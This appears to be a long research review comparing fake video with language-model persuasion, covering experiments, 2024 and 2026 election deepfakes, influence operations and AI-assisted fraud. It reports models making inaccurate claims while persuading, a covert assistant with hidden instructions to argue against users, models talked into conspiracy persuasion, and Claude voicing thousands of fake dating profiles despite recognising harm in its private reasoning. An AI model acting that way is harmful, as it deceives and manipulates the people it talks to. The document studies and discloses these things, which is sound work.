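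The gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests. An apology for being drunk at work confirms the allegation, so the comparison combines the benefit of lying with the harm of confessing. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that people thinking the video was fake accounted for 0.20 of the 1.22-point average difference, or about a sixth. Schiff and colleagues had compared claims that a video was a deepfake with silence, which is a harder test of whether lying helps.

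### What changes as fake video becomes common

Denials probably work against text because everyone knows that people make up stories. As people learn that anyone can fake a video, the same should become true of footage. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a share f of the damaging clips in circulation is fake, viewers can't tell which, innocent politicians always deny, and a share g of guilty ones deny too. After a denial, the chance that the clip is genuine is:

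(1 − f) × g ÷ ((1 − f) × g + f)

If half of the guilty deny, the results are:

| Share of damaging clips that are fake | Chance a clip is genuine, before the denial | After the denial |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |

A denial barely reduces a damaging clip's credibility when fakes are rare, but when half of all damaging clips are fake, it lowers the credibility of an already doubtful clip by 17 points. Guilty politicians therefore benefit from other people's deepfakes without making any themselves.

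Whether viewers believe genuine footage can depend on their party. In an experiment with eight clips, Barari and colleagues included a real recording of Obama hinting to Russia's president that a deal could follow the election. Half of Republicans thought it was authentic, but only 20 per cent of Democrats did. A genuine clip of Trump urging caution over COVID-19 convinced 81 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent of Democrats. People were already dismissing inconvenient footage in 2020, without a politician telling them it was fake.

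Distrust of video also helps innocent people by making their denials more credible. When viewers trusted nearly all video, someone whose face a forger had put into a scandal would have struggled to persuade anyone that the footage was fake. Schiff and colleagues expected such people to get no "truth-teller's dividend". If viewers stop giving video special trust, these people will have a better chance of being believed, but so will politicians caught on a genuine recording.

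## What can a language model do that a fake video cannot?

A language model can respond to what each person says. A video is finished before anyone watches it, so its maker has to guess what viewers will doubt, and everyone sees the same clip. If one person tells a model that a higher minimum wage would close small shops and another worries about inflation, each gets a reply about their own concern. Whoever runs the model writes one set of hidden instructions, called a system prompt, which the software gives the model along with the conversation so far each time it replies. The same prompt can therefore be used in thousands of different conversations at once, and any of them can resume days or weeks later.

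### A conversation compared with a fixed message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much conversation adds to a language model's ability to persuade. Their three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. Some people instead read a 200-word argument written by a model. GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points further in conversation than with its written argument, a gain of 41 per cent, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further, a gain of 52 per cent. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

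The conversations also lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so some of the gain may come from the extra material rather than from the model's answers to objections.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with video. In one part of an experiment with 12,988 people, the issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A genuine campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while typed conversations with four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

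The chatbots were about 50% more persuasive than the video, but they took up several times as much of people's time. They wrote a median of 614 words, which takes about two and a half minutes to read, and people also spent time typing replies. The video may therefore have been more persuasive per minute.

Opinions about candidates are harder to move. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The study itself, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, reports that such effects are larger than researchers usually find for video adverts.

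### Against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) tested leading models against people who were skilled at persuasion or worked in it professionally. British participants discussed one of ten policy questions by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

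| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

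The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

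### Information, tailoring and accuracy

Tailoring arguments to each person made AI models only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, although many people fear this use of AI. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and trained others on personal details such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. One likely reason is that a chatbot without a profile can still respond to whatever the person types.

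Information made more difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as recasting an argument in terms of the other person's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

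The debater study also links persuasiveness to the number of claims. Limiting the AI's speed and length cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. This evidence is still partly correlational, because the limits changed the messages' length, speed and content all at once. Telling a model to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same instruction, its persuasive effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

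More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, when one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed. In such conversations, almost 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

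The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. But readers didn't notice the falsehoods. In the debater study, whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Someone with a bad case can therefore keep making many claims even without enough true ones.

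Training can also make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues built a scoring model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching the 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the method would not be easy to copy, because the researchers made the scoring model by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how much people's opinions changed.

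### Getting people to act

Changing someone's answer on a survey is easier than getting them to do something. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested both with 14,779 British adults. In conversations of about seven minutes, a model tried to persuade each person to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

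In the first experiment, the conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and in the second by 19.7 points. People in the first experiment also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

The chatbot's effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with its effect on signatures, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Instructing it to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of techniques. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did, so much of the chatbot's effect on signing came from getting sympathisers to act.

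The debater study included a similar test with money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

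### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built an assistant with web search and a phone app, and recruited voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks.

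The first group kept the ordinary assistant. The second got an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The third group used the ordinary assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21 per cent of voters and the covert method about 1 per cent, a shift too small to distinguish from chance.

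Much of the gap comes from how seldom the chatbot got a chance to argue. It raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing by that share gives the effect on the people it reached:

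0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity is only part of the explanation. Two further figures from Velez and colleagues help to explain the rest:

| Whose opinions | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the covert chatbot | 0.034 |
| People who received its argument at least once | 0.068 |
| People it reached who also had a natural opening in the day before the survey | 0.14 |
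| People who had one open conversation, tested immediately | 0.36 |

The third row suggests that much of the effect wears off within days. This figure is the least certain, because people who discussed the economy just before the survey may differ from everyone else. The remaining difference probably comes from the strength of the message. In conversations where the subject came up, the covert chatbot used a median of 54 words that mentioned basic income by name, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

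The petition study and the field experiment can therefore both be right. The petition study measured the effect of a seven-minute conversation on a single subject, with a chance to sign immediately afterwards. The field experiment also measured how often such a conversation happens. A paid conversation moved its voters as much as laboratory results would suggest, so they were not unusually stubborn. Laboratory effects are a fair guide to how a persuasive conversation affects a willing participant, but they are a poor guide to a chatbot's effect on the public, which also depends on how many people have such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, were about elections or voting.

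People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. People in the open conversation noticed the persuasion far more, yet they also changed their minds far more. A chatbot can therefore persuade people who know it is trying to, whereas a fake video usually depends on viewers not recognising that it is fake.

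The field experiment tested a general assistant that had to wait for an opening and then be discreet. It doesn't show how persuasive a fake account would be if it chose its own subject, as it could by starting an argument about politics or befriending someone over several weeks.

### Adding a voice and a face

A language model can also supply the words on a fake call, spoken through a cloned voice or an animated face. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calls these live impersonations "interactive deepfakes". It mentions an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive that failed when the target checked for knowledge only the real executive would have. A language model can talk fluently about almost anything, but it would fail the same check unless someone had given it the private information.

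Spoken conversation with a model can change opinions. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a control group who only recorded their own views. The researchers told the model which side to take but not to persuade anyone. On an 11-point scale, it moved people 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when it took that side, and 0.38 points the other way when it took the opposite side. With no assigned side, it moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The experiment had no typed version, so it doesn't show whether voice made the model more persuasive.

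*The Sound of Persuasion* describes a larger experiment in which 4,300 people talked by phone with AI agents that had the same instructions but either a male or a female voice. Male and female voices were equally persuasive overall, but female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with stereotypes about women.

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) is the most direct test of adding a face. The study randomly assigned 576 Americans to a typed conversation with a chatbot, a spoken conversation with one of four animated characters (a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman), or no conversation. Each conversation was about sustainability and lasted at least five minutes. Before and after, participants chose between products in four on-screen pairs, in which one product had less packaging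 than the other.

People who had talked to a character chose 0.4 to 0.6 more low-packaging products than people who had used the typed chatbot. The chatbot had no measurable effect. None of the characters changed how much people were willing to donate or whether they would share climate information. The product choices were hypothetical. Because the character conditions combined a voice, a face and speaking aloud, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

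Thunberg and Watson did not change product choices by a statistically significant margin more than the unnamed woman did. A famous face may therefore add little to a conversation when people know it is synthetic. The researchers had told participants that the faces were synthetic and had made them look like cartoons. Someone who believed they were talking to the real Thunberg might respond differently.

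Other comparisons show less benefit from a voice or face. In *Future You* (2025), people talked to an AI version of their older self through text, a clone of their own voice or a talking avatar, and Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn report that the three had similar effects. In a four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who typed showed more emotion and revealed more about themselves than people who used voice, which would matter to a deceiver who wants someone to confide in a chatbot. In November 2026, *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* described the effect of adding a face to a voice service as something researchers still had to test.

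Speech might weaken the model's main advantage. In the debater study, the AI won by delivering far more text than a person can type, but a voice agent has to talk at a speed people can follow. Saying 294 words aloud takes about two minutes. A human opponent also speaks several times faster than the debaters typed. Nobody appears to have run the same contest by voice.

### What an argument cannot supply

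A chatbot can claim that a minister took a bribe, give the date and the sum, and answer every question about it, but the listener has only its word, whereas a fake video appears to show the money changing hands. Wittenberg and colleagues also found that video's clearest advantage over text was in making people believe that an event took place. Most of the chatbot experiments measured opinions on policy, so they can't show how well a conversation would convince someone that an invented event happened.

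Conversation can still change beliefs about what happened. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Those chatbots were arguing against false beliefs and had real evidence to support their case. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite another experiment in which models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories.

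A video can also reach people who would never talk to a chatbot about politics, because it appears in their feeds and they can share it. A chatbot conversation can persuade only the person having it, and only while they keep replying.

A deceiver could use a language model and fake video together. If someone asked a chatbot for proof, it could send a generated clip that addressed their specific doubt. Nobody appears to have tested how much more convincing a fake clip would make the deception, or whether a poor one would make the person distrust everything the chatbot had already told them.

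## Where have fake video and generated text been used in fraud and politics?

Political campaigns and war propagandists now use fake video on a large scale, and fraudsters have used it to steal millions of dollars. Covert influence operations have relied more on language models to write articles and help manage fake accounts. Analysts who expected propagandists to make little use of deepfakes were largely right until about 2025.

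### What analysts expected

In 2019, Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* reported that security experts thought deepfakes gave propagandists little advantage. Camille François of the analysis company Graphika said that well-funded campaigns stole or reused divisive material because making fakes was inefficient. Darren Linvill, who studies Russian disinformation at Clemson University, thought funny memes would be the bigger problem. A real photograph with a false caption was cheaper and faster to produce than a deepfake, and it contained no trace of manipulation for software to find. Paris and Donovan pointed out the same year that people with ordinary editing tools were already deceiving large audiences.

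Tim Hwang was more worried in a 2020 report for CSET. He expected crude deepfakes to become easier to make but thought detection software could mostly contain them. He saw a greater danger in tailored deepfakes from technically capable groups. Even a campaign with a moderate budget could get what it needed to make them, although it would have to find enough data, spend time training a model and avoid revealing its identity.

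By late 2023, few convincing deepfakes had appeared in the war between Israel and Hamas. Peter Carlyon, in RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023), attributed this partly to the effort involved, citing the months of training and the skilled actor behind the Tom Cruise clips. People spread memes and old footage instead, including a 2020 clip of Kim Jong Un falsely captioned to show him blaming Joe Biden for the war. Carlyon also thought many people share fakes without being fooled. Millions viewed an obviously artificial image of football fans in Madrid holding up a giant Palestinian flag, because they liked what it stood for.

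The argument about the effort of making deepfakes was bound to weaken as the tools improved. Liars may still have little need for them, because a false caption works as well as it ever did.

Forecasters were less sceptical about text. Juršėnas, Karlauskas and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, a report for a NATO research centre, that people could use GPT-3 without any expertise in AI. They expected it to help malicious groups write passable messages on a much larger scale.

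### Seventy-eight cases from the elections of 2024

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan tested fears about AI by reviewing every case in WIRED's database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. They judged whether the maker of each one meant to deceive and, if so, estimated the cost of making something similar without AI.

Half of the 78 cases were not deceptive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. The other 39 were deceptive, including four financial scams that used fake videos of politicians. Kapoor and Narayanan thought someone could have made each of these without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

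The best-known case was a January 2024 phone message in which a clone of Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. One recording was enough for every call, so the savings over hiring an impersonator hardly mattered. The political consultant who hired the magician faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

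Cheapfakes were far more common than deepfakes that year. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, which found seven times as many cheapfakes as AI-generated items among known falsehoods about the American election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, making him appear to predict his opponent's victory.

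These findings support the forecasts of 2019, but the method has weaknesses. The database could include only fakes that somebody had noticed. The ratios count items rather than viewers, so they don't show which kind of fake reached more people. The cost estimates also work best for a single clip. At $300 each, a thousand clips would cost $300,000 to make without AI, compared with about $6,000 to generate under the cost model above.

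The cases also predate Veo 3 and Sora 2. Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that better tools would make much difference, because people look for claims that fit what they already believe and accept crude evidence for them. More fakes would then only compete for the same partisans' attention. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* also argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results.

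### Adverts in the 2026 American midterms

AI video became a normal part of American campaigning in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, searched for adverts made or enhanced with AI. Its staff looked for disclaimers, followed news reports and checked suspicious visuals. The group says its totals are too low because federal law doesn't require anyone to declare the use of AI.

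*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) gives the project's totals for May and September. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Leal, 2026) reports a later count. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the election, cites a figure from the Poynter Institute.

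| Date in 2026 | Adverts identified | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September | At least 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 24 October | More than 200 | Not given |
| 12 November | Not given | $187 million |

Poynter's figure was more than 3,000 times what campaigns spent on such adverts in the 2024 election cycle. That implies a 2024 total of about $62,000 at most, which may be low partly because few of the adverts were identified at the time. About 90 per cent of the 2026 adverts came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

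Some adverts showed real candidates in invented scenes. In one, which eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) called hyper-real, a Senate candidate laughed at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) mentions others that featured defaced Bibles and expensive dinners. These fakes came from domestic political groups that paid to show them on television and online, whereas forecasters had mostly worried about foreign agents and anonymous accounts.

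A year earlier, *Generative Propaganda* (2025) had found that political consultants and influencers usually made their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter a candidate, to avoid legal trouble and protect their reputations. That caution had weakened by the midterms. The share of adverts with an AI disclaimer was 48 per cent in May, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and 31 per cent in September. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that 28 states had passed laws on AI in political adverts, most of which require disclosure rather than ban the adverts.

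The 164 adverts in the September count cost an average of about $490,000 each. Generating a short clip costs a few dollars, so nearly all of this money was presumably spent on showing the adverts. Strategists told the Express Tribune that AI video saved them time and money, but campaigns still had to pay for airtime.

Javaid (2026) concluded in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the adverts failed to change the election results. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won his Senate race in Texas. His win doesn't show that the deepfakes had no effect, because Republicans lost heavily across the country and nobody knows how many votes he would have received without the adverts. Experiments suggest that a single advert moves opinions only slightly, and an effect that small would be very hard to see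 in an election result.

Campaigns are unlikely to give up on the adverts after one bad election. Republican strategists told Javaid that they were still learning how to use AI. According to Javaid's radio report *Postmortem of AI ads*, the data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them aim future adverts at very narrow audiences.

### Fake footage of real wars

Generated video first spread widely in a war in June 2025, when Israel and Iran exchanged strikes. European fact-checkers had expected the usual old footage with false labels, but at first they found none because people in Iran were posting so many genuine videos, according to *The First AI War* from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which coordinates a network of fact-checkers. Some people dismissed real pictures as fake, including one of a body in the rubble in Tehran. Within a day of Iran's retaliation,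 AI-generated scenes of a ruined Tel Aviv were circulating. The three most popular fakes drew more than 100 million views in total, according to the BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*. Pro-Israeli accounts mostly recirculated old clips of Iranian protests with false descriptions.

Fake videos multiplied in 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. EDMO's *AI and more shaping Gulf war perceptions in Europe* (2026) called the volume of AI video unprecedented. In *AI-generated Iran war videos surge*, Thomas Copeland of BBC Verify reported that fake videos and satellite images had drawn hundreds of millions of views. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher in Australia, told him that AI tools could now do in minutes what once required professional video production.

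Money explains some of the fake video posted about the war in Iran. X pays some users according to how often people see their posts, whether or not viewers believe them, and Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* calls this a direct incentive to post sensational material. Governments also used AI-generated media. According to Tuquero (2026), Iran published AI-generated imagery through state-affiliated channels and used fake accounts to spread favourable messages. The official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of him urging Iranians in Farsi to overthrow their government. He doesn't speak Farsi, and Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that the footage was real but the speech was AI-generated.

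The war footage shows how much the earlier forecasts depended on the effort needed to make a fake. Carlyon's observation that convincing deepfakes were missing from a major war was out of date within two years. François's point about efficiency is also weaker now, because typing a description can be quicker than searching for an old clip that fits the story. Most of the popular fakes showed missiles and burning buildings, so the makers didn't need a recognisable face or voice. *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media* (Ward, 2026) describes recycled war clips still spreading alongside the generated ones.

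Hwang was right that crude fakes would become easier to make but too optimistic about detection. Software that catches only a few per cent of generated clips at a tolerable rate of false alarms can't keep them off a large platform. Fact-checkers identified many of the fakes, but some had already reached millions of people.

### Influence operations that used language models

In its September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, describes nine influence operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content that stays within a single community on a single platform) to six.

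| Who ran it or where | What the operators used Claude for | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operative in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | 4 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, posts in six languages | 3 |
| One man's fake-news business in Bangladesh | Headlines, false stories, image descriptions | 3 |
| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports, UN testimony, files on critics | 3 |
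| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysian voters | Software for about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Posts, impersonation of a real activist | 2 |
| One operator in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |
| Four users supplying Russian state media | Articles, captions, voiceover scripts | Not rated |

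The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, backed by more than 250 fake commenters on X. Generating that many articles would cost about $22 at the text price in the cost model above, but most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible response from real readers. The agency changed sides depending on who was paying, and sometimes rewrote one story with opposite political slants for different countries.

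Alice Donovan, a fake journalist, was exposed because her makers copied other people's articles. Language models had since removed the need to copy, but other evidence exposed the agency's network. All its sites used the same hosting, and on 11 September 2025 they published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Such traces support CSET's advice to target the accounts rather than the writing.

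Distribution again mattered more than writing. The highest-rated operation broadcast its material every day on a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had set up in 2017. Users at Russian state media, which already had an audience, translated and rewrote stories with Claude so that claims from Moscow seemed to come from several independent outlets.

Juršėnas and colleagues were therefore right that language models would let a small group produce far more text. Some operators also used Claude for office work. The Russian operative in the Central African Republic had it score staff articles for political loyalty and recommend whom to fire.

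In one case, operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 of an Iranian activist's posts on Telegram, copy his style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to a machine.

Several operators used text and video together. The Bangladeshi operator ran a program that prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. He turned the results into sound and video for livestreams because he was targeting rural Awami League supporters who had trouble reading. The Iranian opposition network gave its articles animated presenters who looked like ordinary Iranians and spoke Persian.

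Anthropic reported only a selection of its most notable cases, so they can't show how common such operations are. The company also can't see what happens to content after it leaves Claude, and it stopped several operations before they could reach an audience. Claude didn't generate images at the time, so an operation that used only video would not appear in the report. Fact-checkers have the opposite bias, since they mostly see posts that have already spread and can easily miss large numbers of dull comments. Covert operations seem to rely on text and war propaganda on video, but this may partly reflect what each source is able to detect.

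### The $25 million video call

Kapoor and Narayanan set aside the four scams in their collection because realistic video may help a fraudster more than a propagandist. A fraudster needs to convince only one person, who may have no prior opinion on the matter and no reason to want the lie to be true.

In January 2024, an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer and asked for a secret transaction. He suspected a scam until he joined a video call on which he thought he saw and heard the chief financial officer and several colleagues. He then transferred about $25 million. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made the fake participants from public videos and sound recordings.

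Making the fake faces and voices took some skill in early 2024. The police thought the fraudsters had prepared the footage beforehand. That would have avoided the problems of swapping faces live, but the fake colleagues couldn't hold a real conversation. Much of the raw material came from the company's own public videos. With the tools of late 2026, a beginner could probably make the video and audio.

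Much of the rest of the fraud would be no easier today. The fraudsters had to find an employee who could move that much money and learn which senior people he would obey. They needed a story that explained the secrecy and a meeting that gave him little chance to ask questions. They also needed bank accounts to receive the payments and enough time to move the money before anyone checked with head office. A question like the one that exposed the fake Ferrari executive might have stopped them.

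The man doubted the written message but trusted the faces on the video call. We can't tell from one case whether video was necessary, since a phone call in the right voice might have worked too. But the call was the kind of tailored deepfake that Hwang feared, except that its makers wanted money rather than political influence. Later that year, the United States Treasury's financial crime unit warned banks about fraud using deepfakes.

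### Scam adverts, romance and phishing

Most deepfake fraud needs far less preparation because the fraudsters show the same video to everyone. The Star's *Deepfake political scam ads surge on Meta platforms, watchdog says* (2025) reports that the Tech Transparency Project found 63 scam advertisers that had spent $49 million on Facebook and Instagram. Some used deepfakes of Donald Trump and other politicians to advertise government payments that didn't exist, and many of the adverts targeted older people. *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams* (Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, 2025) found more than 40 Facebook pages running AI-generated adverts during Canada's 2025 election campaign. The adverts imitated news reports from broadcasters such as CBC to sell fraudulent investments.

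Romance scams depend on conversation, so they suit language models better than video tools. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a bot that generated messages for people running such scams. In the much larger dating-app case in the September 2026 report, an app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as having only human users. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 fake users on the apps, all controlled by Claude, talking with at least 25,000 real people. The fake users sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 500 each. Real users paid for messages and matches with coins they bought in the app.

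About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to take video calls and follow users on social media so that suspicious customers would believe the app was genuine. It also instructed Claude to avoid requests for calls or photographs. The studio automated the written messages but hired people for video calls, the reverse of what someone worried only about deepfakes would expect. It may have found real people cheaper or more reliable than live deepfakes.

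Claude rarely objected, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. Anthropic found some exchanges in which users revealed a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude recognised the harm in its private reasoning but still replied in character.

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to hand over passwords or install harmful software. According to Anthropic, a group linked to Russian espionage built a largely automated phishing operation. AI agents researched and registered web addresses, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for anyone who fell for them, while human operators mostly intervened to adjust the agents' instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email records from at least eight organisations through one of its platforms.

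Fluent emails may have contributed little to this success. The same agents also ran the servers and the fake sign-in process, and they rebuilt the group's malware whenever security products began to detect it. Anthropic concluded that the attacks it saw were of familiar types, but that AI had cut the labour they required.

### What the fraud figures leave out

The figures for these frauds measure different things, so they can't be added up into a total for AI fraud or divided between video, voice and text. Arup's $25 million is one company's loss. The $49 million is what scammers paid for advertising, and their victims' losses could have been larger or smaller. The 25,000 people are dating app users who chatted with fake profiles, and some of them may have spent nothing.

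A single fraud often involves more than one medium. The Arup employee received a written message, then saw faces and heard voices. Even complete bank records would show only that an authorised employee made the transfers, not which part of the deception convinced him.

Statistics on political use have similar gaps. The Wesleyan Media Project counts every advert that sponsors made or enhanced with AI, so a deepfake of an opponent counts the same as an advert with a generated background. The BBC's total for the Iran war combines videos with fake satellite images. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) draws on 1,722 fact-checks from October 2025. Fact-checkers write about the claims that catch their attention, so the record high could partly reflect their choices.

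### Which medium experts fear most

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, surveyed 54 specialists between July 2025 and March 2026. They asked them to rate the threat from AI-generated disinformation on a scale from 1 to 7. Overall, video scored 6.19, audio 5.91, images 5.74 and text 5.57. The order changed with the subject:

| Subject | Highest-rated medium | Rating |
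|---|---|---|
| Politics | Video | 6.31 |
| Social issues | Video | 6.00 |
| Health | Text | 5.80 |
| Finance | Audio | 5.65 |

In health, text had a higher rating than images and video, both at 5.13, and audio, at 5.02. Loth and colleagues suggested that most false health claims reach people in writing, as invented studies or bad advice. The high rating for audio in finance fits the growth of voice-cloning fraud. Asked about the most urgent risks, 78 per cent of the experts chose election interference through deepfake video, 46 per cent chose cyberattacks and 46 per cent chose sexual deepfakes.

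Most of these differences could be due to chance. The margin of error for an average is about 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people:

video: 6.19 ± 1.96 × 1.19 ÷ √54, or about 5.87 to 6.51

text: 5.57 ± 1.96 × 1.36 ÷ √54, or about 5.21 to 5.93

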